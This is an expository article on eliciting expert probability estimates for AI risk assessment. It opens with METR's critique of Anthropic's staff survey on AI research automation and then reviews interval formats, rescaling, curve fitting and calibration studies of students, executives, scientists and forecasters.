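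The survey was biased in the same direction. Its title mentioned ASL-4, a stricter level of safeguards that a positive finding could have triggered, and staff read in its opening lines that their answers would be a main input to the decision on whether to apply it. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered these faults and the small sample minor issues.

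METR considered the answer options a significant problem because the lowest one covered everything from 0% to 50%. Fifteen people who all thought the chance was 1% would have produced the same result as fifteen who all thought it was 45%, yet a company whose researchers all said 45% would hardly call the risk very low. A 50% cut-off only shows whether people think something is more likely than not, while safety decisions usually concern much smaller probabilities. METR recommended letting people enter any percentage, or at least adding an option for less than 1%. It also recommended neutral wording, a larger sample, and a description of how long each person had used the model.

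METR also doubted that employees are calibrated about AI's effect on their work, and cited its own experiments with programmers. In a trial it published in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had slowed them down by 19%. If Anthropic's staff overrated the AI in the same way, the model was weaker than they thought, which is somewhat reassuring. But the trial measured how well people judged help they had already received, while the survey asked staff to predict what a model could do with three months of improvements. METR was especially sceptical about such predictions from people who had spent little time with the model.

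Better answers to the survey question would still not have covered partial automation. If an AI system did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results while humans only chose the direction, research would not be fully automated, but progress could speed up enormously. METR also wanted an explicit argument for assuming that AI research will be automated before other dangerous fields.

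METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. Its own tests of the model supported this, and months of public use had produced no credible reports that Opus 4.6 was automating a dangerous field of science. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. If the conclusion had been wrong, Anthropic's method might not have revealed the error.

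METR (2026) published two versions of the review because it expected Anthropic to make two small changes to the report. Anthropic would clarify that one person had never directly answered, and would add that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the supporting software. The updated review drops the complaints about those two points and keeps the others, including the one about the answer options. METR was not fully independent, because it worked under a nondisclosure agreement and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing from the review, and METR wants to limit the company's power in future to redacting sensitive information.

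An IDEA panel would have avoided most of these problems with little extra work. An outside organiser could have collected percentages from staff and outsiders under code names, let everyone discuss what "drop-in replacement" meant, and then asked each of them for a second private answer. The discussion would have replaced the direct messages and exposed misreadings that made answers too high as well as those that made them too low.

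### How Anthropic judged its later models

Anthropic surveyed 18 employees about its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview. One thought the company already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought the model had a 50% chance of becoming one with three months of work on the supporting software. Anthropic didn't follow up this time, though it suspected that a clarifying conversation would have lowered the numbers, as before. This avoided correcting answers in only one direction, but it also left any misreadings in place.

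Because four people answered 50%, the panel's average would be 11% even if the other 14 had thought a drop-in replacement impossible. If those 14 had each answered 10%, the average would be 19%, and if they had each answered 40%, it would be 42%. These averages are not estimates of the chance that the model crosses Anthropic's capability threshold, which requires a model to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or to roughly double the pace of AI progress.

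Anthropic called the survey results "consistent with" the model not being a drop-in replacement. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that this was the wrong test, since the results don't rule out that it is one. He is right that a company trying to rule something out needs evidence that would look different if the thing were true. The survey doesn't provide that evidence, since one of the 18 employees said the model already was a drop-in replacement and four gave it an even chance of becoming one soon.

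The survey also asked staff how much AI had raised their productivity, and their estimates averaged roughly a fourfold gain over having no AI assistance. Anthropic argued that research progress rises much more slowly than individual productivity, partly because experiments need computing power, and that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger. If progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, those figures imply that a fourfold gain speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.3. If progress instead grew with the square root of productivity, the same gain would double the pace. The conclusion therefore depends at least as much on Anthropic's estimate of this relationship as on the survey, and the company published no range for that estimate.

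Anthropic's main stated reason for deciding that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold was instead that employees had used it heavily in their daily work and it did not seem close to replacing them. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of applying the company's safety policy, made this judgement after talking to staff and observing their work. Staff had also claimed several times that the model had made a major research contribution by itself. Anthropic investigated each claim and found that the contribution was real but either smaller than people had first thought or different in kind. It acknowledged that checking only positive claims introduces some selection bias. Anthropic was less confident in its conclusion about the threshold than it had been for any earlier model, and admitted that the basis for it was hard to show to outsiders.

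In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported no staff survey on the question. As with Claude Mythos 5, released in between, Anthropic based its judgment mainly on the fact that the model did not seem close to replacing researchers in day-to-day use. Its other reason was that it saw no sustained doubling of its pace of progress caused by AI. Its internal measures of this combine staff's estimates of their own productivity with records of how they use the model and what they produce, and it publishes only some of them, for competitive reasons. Dropping a flawed survey is understandable, but it leaves outsiders with less to check. After the February survey, they could at least find out that five people had not at first chosen the lowest answer, whereas an overall impression gathered by one officer includes no count of dissenters and no range.

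The blogger Zvi had already written in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic was relying on "vibes" because its formal tests were no longer very informative, though every other developer's system was worse. According to an article carried by Webull, Anthropic's August Risk Report rated the risk from automated research as "low", up from "very low" in February. The company still didn't believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research, but was less confident of this because its most concrete tests had stopped registering improvements. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have asked outsiders to review the August report but, as Zvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report*, had not done so.

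## Drawing a median and an interval from one expert

Organisers can ask each expert for private estimates in several formats, which often produce different intervals even though they should produce the same one. In experiments, changing the format has typically changed the share of people's intervals that contain the true value by about 20 percentage points, and in one case by 45.

In the rewritten malware question from the Cybench pilot, for example, the expert estimates how many of 100 criminal groups would succeed, and the expert's best guess is about 30.

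### What the expert has to do

In the most direct format, organisers ask the expert for fixed quantiles, usually the 5% and 95% quantiles and the median. They can also ask for a 90% interval and let the expert give both ends at once. *Overconfidence in Estimation* (Block and Harper, 1991) describes another version, in which the expert gives the 25% and 75% quantiles, which enclose a 50% interval.

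Bisection asks the expert to split ranges into equally likely parts, so the expert never has to think about a figure like 95%. The organiser first asks for the number that the truth is equally likely to exceed or fall short of, and the expert says 30. The organiser then asks the expert to suppose that the truth is below 30, and to give the number that splits that range into two equally likely parts. The expert says 22, and answers 40 to the matching question about the range above 30. These answers give a 50% interval from 22 to 40. Splitting the outer ranges again gives a 75% interval, and a third round gives 87.5%. The later questions are odder, because the expert has to imagine learning one improbable thing after another, and each answer depends on the one before.

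In the chips and bins method, the organiser divides the scale into bins, say 0 to 10 groups, 10 to 20 and so on, and gives the expert 20 chips, each worth 5% probability. The expert stacks chips on the bins until the piles match their beliefs. People who dislike probabilities often find this easier, and they can see their distribution as they build it. But experts can't express a 1% chance with a 5% chip, so they must either overstate the probability of an unlikely outcome or leave its bin empty.

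Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, proposed a format in which the expert types a probability for every bin and the total must come to 100%. They called it SPIES, for Subjective Probability Interval Estimates. The expert might answer:

| Groups that succeed | 0–10 | 10–20 | 20–30 | 30–40 | 40–50 | 50–60 | 60–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
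| Probability | 3% | 15% | 32% | 25% | 13% | 7% | 5% |

The organisers calculate a 90% interval from the expert's bin probabilities, because the expert does not state one. They start with the most probable bin and repeatedly add whichever neighbouring bin is more probable. The four bins from 10 to 50 hold 85%. Adding all of the next bin would take the total past 90%, so they add five-sevenths of it, and the interval runs from 10 to about 57. The procedure is meant to give a short interval, so the remaining 10% need not split evenly, and here 3% lies below the interval and 7% above it. Anyone who needs the 5% and 95% quantiles should calculate them directly, and for these answers they are about 11 and 60.

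The four-step question lets the expert choose the level of confidence. The organiser asks for the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and a best guess, then asks how confident the expert is that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values. The IDEA protocol uses all four steps for quantities but omits the confidence question for the probability of a single event.

### Experiments on the formats

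Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, compared people who stated an 80% interval as a single range with people who gave its two ends separately, each with 90% confidence. Both tasks define the same interval, but the people who gave the ends separately were less overconfident. Matthew Mandelkern and a co-author cite a comparison in which 80% intervals contained the truth 39% of the time when people stated a range and 57% of the time when they gave separate ends. A likely reason is that someone looking for a low number thinks of reasons why the truth might be low, then has to start again for the high one. Soll and Klayman also found that some participants' intervals were only 40% as wide as they needed to be.

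Haran and colleagues tested SPIES in three experiments, all with members of the public and all with 90% intervals:

| Participants | Question | Hit rate, interval stated directly | Hit rate, SPIES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 103 people in Pittsburgh | The city's high temperature in a month's time | 74% | 88% |
| 116 online workers | Washington's high temperature in a month's time | 29% | 74% |
| 334 people in Pittsburgh | The years in which 16 US presidents were first elected | 54% | 77% |

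The two temperature experiments are weaker evidence than the one on presidents. In Pittsburgh, the actual temperatures on the days in question all fell between 67°F and 73°F, so the participants were in effect answering one question 103 times, and a week of unusual weather could have reversed the result. The 29% in the Washington experiment comes from only 24 people. The experiment on presidents is the best of the three because the true answers were spread over a century and every participant used both formats. In that experiment, the hit rate with SPIES was still 13 percentage points below 90%.

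In the first experiment, Haran and colleagues also asked for the 5% and 95% quantiles separately. This time the hit rate was the same 74% as for intervals stated directly, even though the average interval was 33°F wide instead of 24°F. A few people had given enormous intervals, which raised the average width without capturing many more true values. Asking for the two ends separately is still worthwhile because it takes little extra effort, but organisers shouldn't rely on it to improve the hit rate.

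SPIES did not bring the middles of people's intervals closer to the truth in any of the experiments. In the experiment on presidents, it just made the intervals twice as wide, at 36 years instead of 18. Haran and colleagues think that filling in every bin makes people consider values they would otherwise have ignored. In support of this, they found that people who stated intervals directly after using SPIES gave intervals of 21 years, compared with 16 years for people who hadn't yet used it. In an earlier method by Winman, Hansson and Juslin, a computer shows people an interval and widens or narrows it until they give it the desired probability. This method also reduced overprecision, but people went back to narrow intervals as soon as they had to produce their own.

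Some of the improvement from SPIES probably comes from the width of its bins. The bins for the presidents were whole decades. A person who was certain that Truman was first elected between 1946 and 1950 could say so directly, but under SPIES would have to put 100% on the 1940s and receive an interval nine years wide. The Washington experiment supports this. When Haran and colleagues cut the scale into 20 bins instead of 10, people gave some probability to more bins (6.4 on average, up from 4.2), but not enough to offset the smaller bins, so their intervals were narrower. The hit rate did not differ significantly between the two versions. Organisers who use SPIES should choose the bins before they see any answers and publish them with the results, because the choice affects the width of the intervals.

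All these participants were amateurs. *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) provides the main evidence from professionals, in three studies of the four-step question. In two of them, 21 and 24 epidemiologists and public health experts predicted rates of infectious disease, and in the third, 34 ecologists and biologists predicted populations of marine invertebrates. Across the studies, 80% intervals contained the true value 68% of the time. Speirs-Bridge and colleagues call this a substantial improvement on earlier research, though that research involved different people and questions. Two of the studies made a fairer comparison, testing the four-step question against a three-point version that fixes the confidence level in advance. The four-step question did better by 0.61 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04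 to 1.18), so it probably helps, but the effect could be anywhere from negligible to large.

No experiment has settled which format is best. Grigore, Peters and colleagues (2016) noted in *A comparison of two methods for expert elicitation in health technology assessments* that there was little research to favour any method over the others. For a panel on AI risk, the four-step question seems a reasonable default because it is quick and researchers have tried it on real experts. SPIES is worth the extra time on the one or two quantities that most affect the result.

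### Does the order matter?

In both IDEA and SHELF, the expert gives the ends of the interval before the best guess. This order is meant to limit anchoring, the tendency to start from a number already in mind and adjust too little. An expert who has just written "30" may set both ends of the interval too close to 30. Starting with the extremes is meant to produce a wider interval and a better-informed best guess.

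In *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2020) tested whether it matters if people give their best guess before or after their interval. They ran three online experiments with 550 adults in total, half of whom gave their best guess first and half last. Each person answered 18 questions with percentages, such as what share of an adult's bones are in the head. Nobody could look up the answers to two-thirds of the questions, which asked about the other participants' habits and knowledge. The intervals were about 42 percentage points wide in both groups, and the order made no significant difference to people's confidence or to how often their intervals contained the right answer.

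Best guesses were off by about 20 points when they came last and 22 when they came first. The difference was significant for only one of the nine combinations of experiment and question type, but Mandel and colleagues found a small benefit from asking for the ends of the interval first when they pooled all three experiments. They conclude that the extra questions aren't worth asking just to improve the best guess. This is right, but an organiser who estimates risk needs the interval anyway and may as well ask for the ends first. Earlier studies disagree about how the order affects the interval. Soll and Klayman found that it made no difference to hit rates, while Block and Harper found that people who wrote down a best guess first gave better calibrated intervals, the opposite of what anchoring would predict.

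An anchor can also be a number that someone else supplies. In *Interval Elicitation of Forecasts in a Prediction Market Reveals Lack of Anchoring* (2014), Olson, Twardy and colleagues studied an online market in which people forecast world events by editing a shared probability. They randomly assigned about half of the 2,551 people who registered to give a lowest, highest and best estimate before seeing the market's current figure. Once they saw it, this group moved towards it, and their first edits were much like those of people who had seen the figure from the start. Following the market didn't make their forecasts less accurate. Olson and colleagues therefore argue that the market's influence was not a bias, since its figure contains information.

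The study was too small to rule out a modest effect in either direction, because only 80 people in one group and 145 in the other edited any forecast that could be scored. It also provides little evidence about anchors less reliable than a market price. In the Cybench pilot, the final estimates for the easiest task were all within three points of the 25% baseline the organisers had supplied. Perhaps the experts rightly thought that such a weak model would hardly help, or perhaps they stayed near the number they were given. Asking each expert for their own baseline before showing them the official one would help distinguish these explanations, and would take about a minute.

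### Rescaling the four-step answer

Because experts choose their own confidence levels, their four-step intervals aren't directly comparable. Suppose the malware expert gives a lowest value of 20%, a highest value of 50%, a best guess of 30% and a confidence of 60%. The organisers want an 80% interval, so they have to stretch this one. The usual rule multiplies each arm of the interval, meaning the distance from the best guess to one end, by the desired confidence divided by the stated confidence:

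lower end = 30 − (30 − 20) × 80/60 ≈ 17%

upper end = 30 + (50 − 30) × 80/60 ≈ 57%

This rule is simple, but it implies that the expert is certain the truth lies between 13% and 63%. If the original arms contain 60% of the probability and lengthening them adds probability at the same rate, the total reaches 100% when the arms are 1.67 times as long. The expert never claimed such certainty, and gave a 40% chance that the truth lies outside a narrower range.

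With most beliefs, values become gradually less likely with distance from the best guess, so each extra slice of probability takes a longer stretch of the scale. In a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve), the middle 60% extends 0.84 standard deviations each way and the middle 80% extends 1.28. The arms therefore need to grow by a factor of 1.52 instead of 1.33:

| Desired interval | Proportional rule | Normal shape |
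|---|---|---|
| 80% | 17% to 57% | 15% to 60% |
| 90% | 15% to 60% | 10% to 69% |
| 95% | 14% to 62% | 7% to 77% |

The gap is small at 80% and grows quickly after that. The proportional rule's 90% interval is almost exactly the 80% interval under a normal shape. When the expert is more confident than the organisers require, the rule errs the other way and leaves the interval too wide. Shrinking a 95% interval to 80% multiplies the arms by 0.84 under the proportional rule, but by 0.65 under a normal shape.

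Changing the assumed shape of the distribution won't correct most of the overprecision, however. Mandel and colleagues used the proportional rule to convert participants' answers into 80% intervals, which had hit rates of 65%, 67% and 62% in the three experiments. Participants stated an average confidence of about 74%, so the rule lengthened a typical interval by less than 10%, and a normal shape would have lengthened it by less than 20%. If the errors were roughly normal, the rescaled intervals would need to be 37% longer to raise a hit rate of 65% to 80%. Most of the shortfall came from participants' overconfidence in the ranges they chose, rather than from the rescaling.

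Any rescaling based on the expert's stated confidence carries this error over. Suppose the malware expert's "60%" intervals contain the truth only 45% of the time. Assuming a normal shape, the arms would have to grow by a factor of 2.14, and the 80% interval would run from 9% to 73%. Organisers can make this correction only if they have a record of the expert's earlier answers, and it may stop working if the expert learns of it and adjusts. A contributor to *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), a discussion on a statistics blog, argued that overprecision is a psychological problem that no mathematical method will fix consistently, though changing how people think about the question might help a lot. The results for SPIES give this view some support.

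### Fitting a curve

SaferAI's risk model needs a complete probability distribution for every quantity, not just a median and an interval, because it uses Monte Carlo simulation to combine the malware stage with the other stages of an attack. The simulation draws thousands of random values for each quantity and multiplies them to produce a spread of results.

The organisers choose a family of curves and find the one that best fits the expert's answers. The malware expert gave a 60% probability to the range between 20% and 50%. If we split the remaining 40% evenly and treat the best guess of 30% as the median, the curve should have 20% of its probability below 20%, half below 30% and 80% below 50%. A computer adjusts the curve's two parameters to minimise the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and these targets.

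For an unknown probability, the natural family is the beta distribution, because it is confined to the range from 0% to 100%. A lognormal distribution has no upper limit, but people often use it for small probabilities and for quantities such as financial damage. Here a beta with parameters 2.5 and 5 fits about as well as any beta can, and the best lognormal has a median of 31% and a standard deviation of 0.55 on the scale of natural logarithms:

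| | Beta | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 32% | 31% |
| Middle 80% | 13% to 56% | 15% to 62% |
| 95% quantile | 62% | 76% |
| Belief that the true value is above 70% | 1.9% | 6.7% |
| Belief that the true value is above 100% | 0% | 1.6% |

The beta and the lognormal have almost the same median, but they differ on high success rates. A developer who wants to know how likely it is that more than 70 groups in 100 would succeed would get about 1 in 50 from the beta and about 1 in 15 from the lognormal, and nothing the expert has said favours either. The lognormal also gives a 1.6% chance that more than 100 groups in 100 succeed, which is impossible and a good reason not to use it for a probability of this size. For a quantity near 0.3%, this flaw hardly matters because the impossible values are so far above the estimate.

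The easiest remedy is to show the expert the fitted curve, as a SHELF facilitator does with a group. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (Falconer, Frank and colleagues, 2022) recommends software such as SHELF and MATCH partly because it draws the curve immediately. An expert who sees that the lognormal gives a 7% chance of more than 70 successes, and says it should be 3%, has given new information about the tail. Organisers should ask whether the curve's probability looks right at whichever value matters for the decision, even if that value is far from the expert's best guess.

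Organisers also need to know what the expert meant by "best guess". Murray and colleagues treat it as the mode, the single most likely value, while other organisers treat it as the median. The two are equal in a symmetrical distribution, but beliefs about rare events are usually lopsided. In the lognormal example from the opening section, with a median of 0.3% and a 90% interval from 0.1% to 0.9%, the mode is 0.19%. If an expert with an equally wide lognormal belief gives 0.3% as the most likely value, the median is 0.47%. An organiser who records 0.3% as the median understates the expert's median by more than a third. Organisers can avoid this by asking explicitly for the median.

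### Very small probabilities

Response formats that work for a probability of 30% tend to fail at 0.3%. Mandel and colleagues had people answer on a slider that moved in whole percentage points, which was fine for their questions. On that slider, an expert whose estimate is 0.3% must choose between "impossible" and 1%, which is more than three times too high. If the same expert placed chips worth 5% each on ten equal bins from 0% to 100%, all the chips would land in the first bin.

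Rescaling can also produce a negative probability. Suppose an expert gives a lowest value of 0.1%, a highest of 0.9%, a best guess of 0.3% and a confidence of 60%. If we multiply the distance from the best guess to each end by 1.52, the lower end falls slightly below zero. It makes more sense to stretch ratios than distances. Each end is a factor of three from the best guess, and raising three to the power of 1.52 gives 5.3, so the 80% interval runs from about 0.06% to 1.6%. The proportional rule, applied to distances, would give an upper end of only 1.1%.

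An odds scale spaces the possible answers by ratio. Its marks might run 1 in 10, 1 in 30, 1 in 100, 1 in 300 and so on, so that each step is roughly a factor of three and rare events get as much room as common ones. Some AI risk assessors use broader bands. Murray and colleagues describe a scheme by Wisakanto and colleagues with a ten-level matrix whose bands span orders of magnitude. Such wide bands reflect how little anyone knows, but they are too coarse for some decisions. A band from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 would contain the entire interval from 0.1% to 0.9%, so if an expert chose that band, a regulator with a limit of 0.5% could not tell whether the expert thought the risk was acceptable.

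"1 in N" is easier to read than a string of zeros, but it can cause other errors. A larger N means a lower probability, so an expert asked for the "highest" value may write down the largest N. Averaging the Ns instead of the probabilities also understates the risk. The average of 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 is 0.55%, or about 1 in 180, but averaging the Ns gives 1 in 550, a third of the risk. An expert who says "once in 300 years" may be picturing a long quiet period followed by an attack, even though the same annual probability applies next year.

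The organiser can also ask the expert to compare the harm with an event of known probability. With a probability wheel, the expert chooses between a prize if the wheel stops on a grey slice and the same prize if the harm occurs. The organiser resizes the slice until the expert has no preference. A slice of 0.3% would be about one degree wide, so coin tosses work better for rare events. Eight heads in a row have a probability of 1 in 256, or 0.39%, and ten in a row 1 in 1,024, or just under 0.1%. An expert who would rather bet on eight heads than on a successful attack next year, but would rather bet on the attack than on ten heads, has placed the annual probability between 0.1% and 0.39%.

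The organiser can also vary the stakes. Falconer and colleagues describe a choice between two bets. In the first, the expert wins $A if the event happens and loses $B if it doesn't. The second reverses the wins and losses. Preferring the first bet implies a probability of at least B/(A + B), which is 1 in 1,000 when A is 999 and B is 1. Building a whole distribution this way would be exhausting, so they suggest using bets to check a few answers that the expert has already given. The bets have to be imaginary, and some experts will find it distasteful to bet on a catastrophe, which is another reason to use only a few.

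The response scale can change the answer even when the experts are used to judging risk. Paul Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor reported in 2000 that forensic clinicians gave the same psychiatric patients lower probabilities of violence when the response scale offered more small values. Equivalent wordings also led to different decisions. When clinicians read that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit a violent act, 41% refused to discharge the patient, compared with 21% when they read that similar patients had a 20% chance of doing so. This is probably because "20 out of 100" makes people picture 20 violent patients.

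Bins can cause the same problem. Falconer and colleagues list among the common biases a tendency to spread probability evenly over the categories offered. Suppose an expert with no firm view of an annual attack probability does this with four bins: below 0.01%, 0.01% to 0.1%, 0.1% to 1%, and above 1%. The expert has then put 25% on a value above 1%. With five bins, the same habit could put 40% there: below 0.1%, 0.1% to 0.3%, 0.3% to 1%, 1% to 3%, and above 3%. The organiser would have raised the apparent risk just by changing the bins.

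With a panel of six or eight, organisers can best test how much the response format matters by asking each expert the critical question twice, in different formats and some time apart. Giving half of such a small panel one scale and half another would mostly show differences between people. If someone answers 1 in 1,000 on the odds scale and then prefers a bet on the attack to a bet on eight heads in a row, the two answers differ by at least a factor of about four. The organiser can show the expert both answers and ask which one they want to keep.

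## How often stated intervals contain the true value

An expert who gives matching answers in two formats is consistent but may still be wrong. To learn whether an expert's intervals are reliable, organisers must compare many of them with the true values.

### Hit rates and the interval score

Suppose an expert gives 90% intervals for 20 quantities. If the expert is calibrated, about 18 of the intervals should contain the true value, but 13% of calibrated experts would get 16 or fewer by chance. Only about 0.04% would get 12 or fewer, so an expert with 12 is almost certainly giving intervals that are too narrow or in the wrong place. Scores in between are harder to judge. If organisers reject anyone who gets 15 or fewer, they will wrongly reject about 4% of calibrated experts and accept about 24% of experts whose 90% intervals contain the true value only 70% of the time.

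These figures apply only if each of the 20 answers is right or wrong independently of the others. If all of them concern cybercrime next year, one unexpected event could make most of them wrong at once.

The hit rate also ignores width. Someone who knows nothing can reach exactly 90% by giving absurdly wide intervals for 18 questions and absurdly wrong ones for the other two. The interval score closes this loophole by charging for width as well as for misses:

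interval score = width + (2/α) × distance of any miss

Here α is the probability the expert assigns to values outside the interval. For an 80% interval α is 0.2, so each unit by which the interval misses the true value adds 10 points to the score. Lower scores are better. If the true value is 30, an 80% interval from 10 to 20 has a width of 10 and misses by 10, so it scores 10 + 10 × 10 = 110. An interval from 0 to 40 is four times as wide but contains the true value, so it scores 40.

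Because of the factor 2/α, experts get the best expected score by reporting their intervals honestly. Raising the upper end of an 80% interval by one unit adds one point to the penalty for width, but removes ten points if the truth is higher still. Raising it therefore lowers the expected penalty as long as the expert sees more than a 10% chance that the truth lies above it, so the best upper end is the expert's real 90% quantile. By the same reasoning, the best lower end is the 10% quantile. The score is in the units of the question, so comparisons are fair only between experts who answered the same questions.

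### Students, executives and scientists

The classic experiment is from 1969. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa, in *A progress report on the training of probability assessors* (1982), asked students, most of them at Harvard Business School, to estimate ten quantities. All of them knew the basics of decision analysis. Half the true values should have fallen inside the students' 50% intervals, but only a third did. Alpert and Raiffa also asked for outer limits, which they described differently to four groups:

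| Outer limits requested | True values outside them | If calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 99% quantiles | 46% | 2% |
| 0.1% and 99.9% quantiles | 40% | 0.2% |
| Minimum and maximum possible values | 47% | almost none |
| "Astonishingly" low and high values | 38% | very few |

The students seem to have had roughly the same extreme values in mind however the question was worded. Later laboratory studies found similar results. *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986) reported that 20% to 40% of true values typically fell outside people's 98% intervals. According to Haran, 90% intervals typically contain the true value about half the time.

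Senior finance executives forecasting the stock market have more at stake and more specialist knowledge than students answering quiz questions. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) reports quarterly surveys of these executives from June 2001 to March 2011. Each executive gave an expected return on the S&P 500 for the coming year, a low figure that the actual return had a 1-in-10 chance of falling below, and a high figure that it had a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding. The low and high figures define an 80% interval. Across 13,346 forecasts, these intervals contained the actual return 36% of the time. The return fell below the interval in 31% of cases and above it in 33%, so general optimism or pessimism doesn't explain the misses.

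The effective sample is smaller than 13,346 answers, because all the executives in a survey were forecasting the same number and the one-year periods overlapped. Ben-David and colleagues put the standard error of the hit rate at 7.8 percentage points, compared with about 0.4 if the answers had been independent. The hit rate is still more than five standard errors below 80%. They cite a replication that found the same 36% hit rate among Japanese chief executives.

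The average interval was 14.5 percentage points wide, from −2.7% to 11.8%. Between 1950 and 2011, the middle 80% of actual returns ran from −13.4% to 28.8%, a width of 42.2 points, and only about 3% of the executives gave an interval that wide. Foresight could justify a narrower range than the historical one, but the executives' forecasts were not significantly related to actual returns. On the interval score, where lower is better, the average interval beats the historical range only if it contains the return or misses it by less than 2.8 points. For a return of 8%, the average interval scores 14.5 and the historical range scores 42.2, while for a return of −20% they score 187.5 and 108.2.

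Henrion and Fischhoff examined historical measurements of the fundamental constants and found that even physicists, who state an uncertainty with every measurement, consistently underestimated their errors. Scientists can calculate the random scatter in their data, but they have to judge how far an unnoticed flaw in the apparatus or the theory might have shifted the result. Between 1935 and 1941, several measurements of the speed of light agreed on a value 17 km/s below the one accepted today.

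Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, extended this to 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. He took pairs of measurements of the same quantity and divided the gap between them by their combined standard uncertainty. If the stated uncertainties were right and the errors followed a normal distribution, few pairs would differ by more than two of these units and almost none by more than five:

| Share of pairs differing by more than | 1 unit | 2 units | 5 units |
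|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 32% | 5% | 0.00006% |
| Nuclear physics | 38% | 16% | 3.3% |
| Particle physics | 41% | 16% | 2.4% |
| Medical research | 47% | 18% | 2.0% |
| Physical constants | 42% | 22% | 7.8% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 58% | 35% | 12% |

In nuclear physics, the share of pairs that differ by more than one unit is only slightly too high, but the share that differ by more than five units is tens of thousands of times too high. So stated uncertainties can be roughly right about ordinary errors and badly wrong about large ones. Some large errors come from causes that nobody had thought of. For the first five years of the LEP collider near Geneva, physicists didn't know that current leaking from nearby electric railways was disturbing their measurements of a particle's mass. Bailey's method probably also misses some errors, because two laboratories that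 make the same mistake will agree.

Most experts on formal elicitation panels are also poorly calibrated, despite having a facilitator and carefully written questions. Falconer and colleagues cite a finding that as few as 65% of experts' 95% intervals contained the truth. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Roger Cooke reviewed 33 professionally run panel studies from the preceding decade. Organisers of such studies calculate how likely an expert would be to do at least as badly as they did on the seed questions if their stated probabilities were right. Most of the experts failed this test at the usual 5% level. An expert can also fail by consistently estimating too high or too low, so not every failure is due to overprecision.

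The largest recent study, Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), asked for the probability that a statement was true instead of an interval. It analysed 63,130 judgements by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. Statements that officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Friedman scored each official by the average squared difference between their probabilities and the truth. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to everything would score 0.25. The average official scored 0.28, and 68% did worse than 0.25. The officials had some knowledge, since the statements they rated as more probable were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. These were quick survey answers, so they show officials' intuitions and not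 the quality of a considered intelligence report. An earlier study of 1,514 forecasts that Canadian intelligence analysts made in their real work found that the analysts were underconfident.

### Why weather forecasters do better

In two studies from the 1970s, Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler asked weather forecasters for quantiles of the next day's high temperature. The forecasters' 75% intervals contained the actual temperature in 73% of 132 cases in one study and 79% of 432 in the other. Only a handful of forecasters took part, but in much larger records, rain forecasts matched outcomes equally well. In the year from April 1967, the US Weather Bureau's stated chances of rain in the period immediately ahead differed from the observed frequencies by an average of three percentage points.

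Forecasters were not always so well calibrated. In 1951, eight professionals in Salt Lake City gave a researcher probabilities of rain that were too high across most of the scale. Murphy credited the improvement to experience with probabilities. A forecaster answers nearly the same question every day and learns the answer the next day. *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (Panko, 2003) reviews similar findings from other occupations. Expert bridge players, who analyse the result of every hand, are well calibrated. Blackjack dealers see as many cards but have no reason to study the outcomes, and they are no better calibrated at blackjack than anyone else.

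Feedback has to be frequent as well as clear. The finance executives could easily check their forecasts, but only a year later. Ben-David and colleagues took 1,185 pairs of answers that the same executive had given at least a year apart, and compared the volatility implied by each answer with the volatility implied by option prices. If the executive's figure was below the option-implied figure the first time, there was a 98% chance that it would be below it again the next time.

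Even good feedback usually corrects overconfidence only partly. After Alpert and Raiffa showed three groups of students their results and urged them to widen their intervals, the share of true values outside the 98% intervals fell from 39% to 23% in two groups and from 21% to 9% in the third. In another study, one expert predicted attendance at two local cinemas for 175 films over more than a year and learned the result each time. The expert's 50% intervals still contained the true value only 37% of the time, and any improvement came in the first few days.

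People who forecast the weather are not always calibrated either. In 1971 Carl-Axel Staël von Holstein reported on 28 participants who forecast temperatures up to five days ahead and total rainfall over five days. About 30% of the outcomes fell outside the 98% intervals that their answers implied. These forecasts were less routine than forecasts of the next day's temperature. Experts on AI risk are in a worse position than any of these groups, because their questions are new each time and outcomes are rare.

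### Small samples, informative answers and anchors

In 2007 Peter Juslin, Anders Winman and Patrik Hansson proposed that people judge a quantity by recalling a few similar cases and assume that these cases represent the whole population. A handful of cases usually spans too narrow a range. Suppose someone recalls four at random and takes the lowest and highest as the limits. A fifth case is equally likely to take any of the five places in the ranking, and in two of them it falls outside the limits, so the hit rate is three in five. In general:

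hit rate = (n − 1)/(n + 1)

If an expert sets an interval from the lowest to the highest of nine remembered cases, it has an 80% chance of containing the next value, assuming all the cases are random draws from the same distribution. Reaching 90% takes 19 cases. The finance executives' intervals contained the true value 36% of the time, which is about what they would have achieved by picking two past years at random and using those two returns as the limits.

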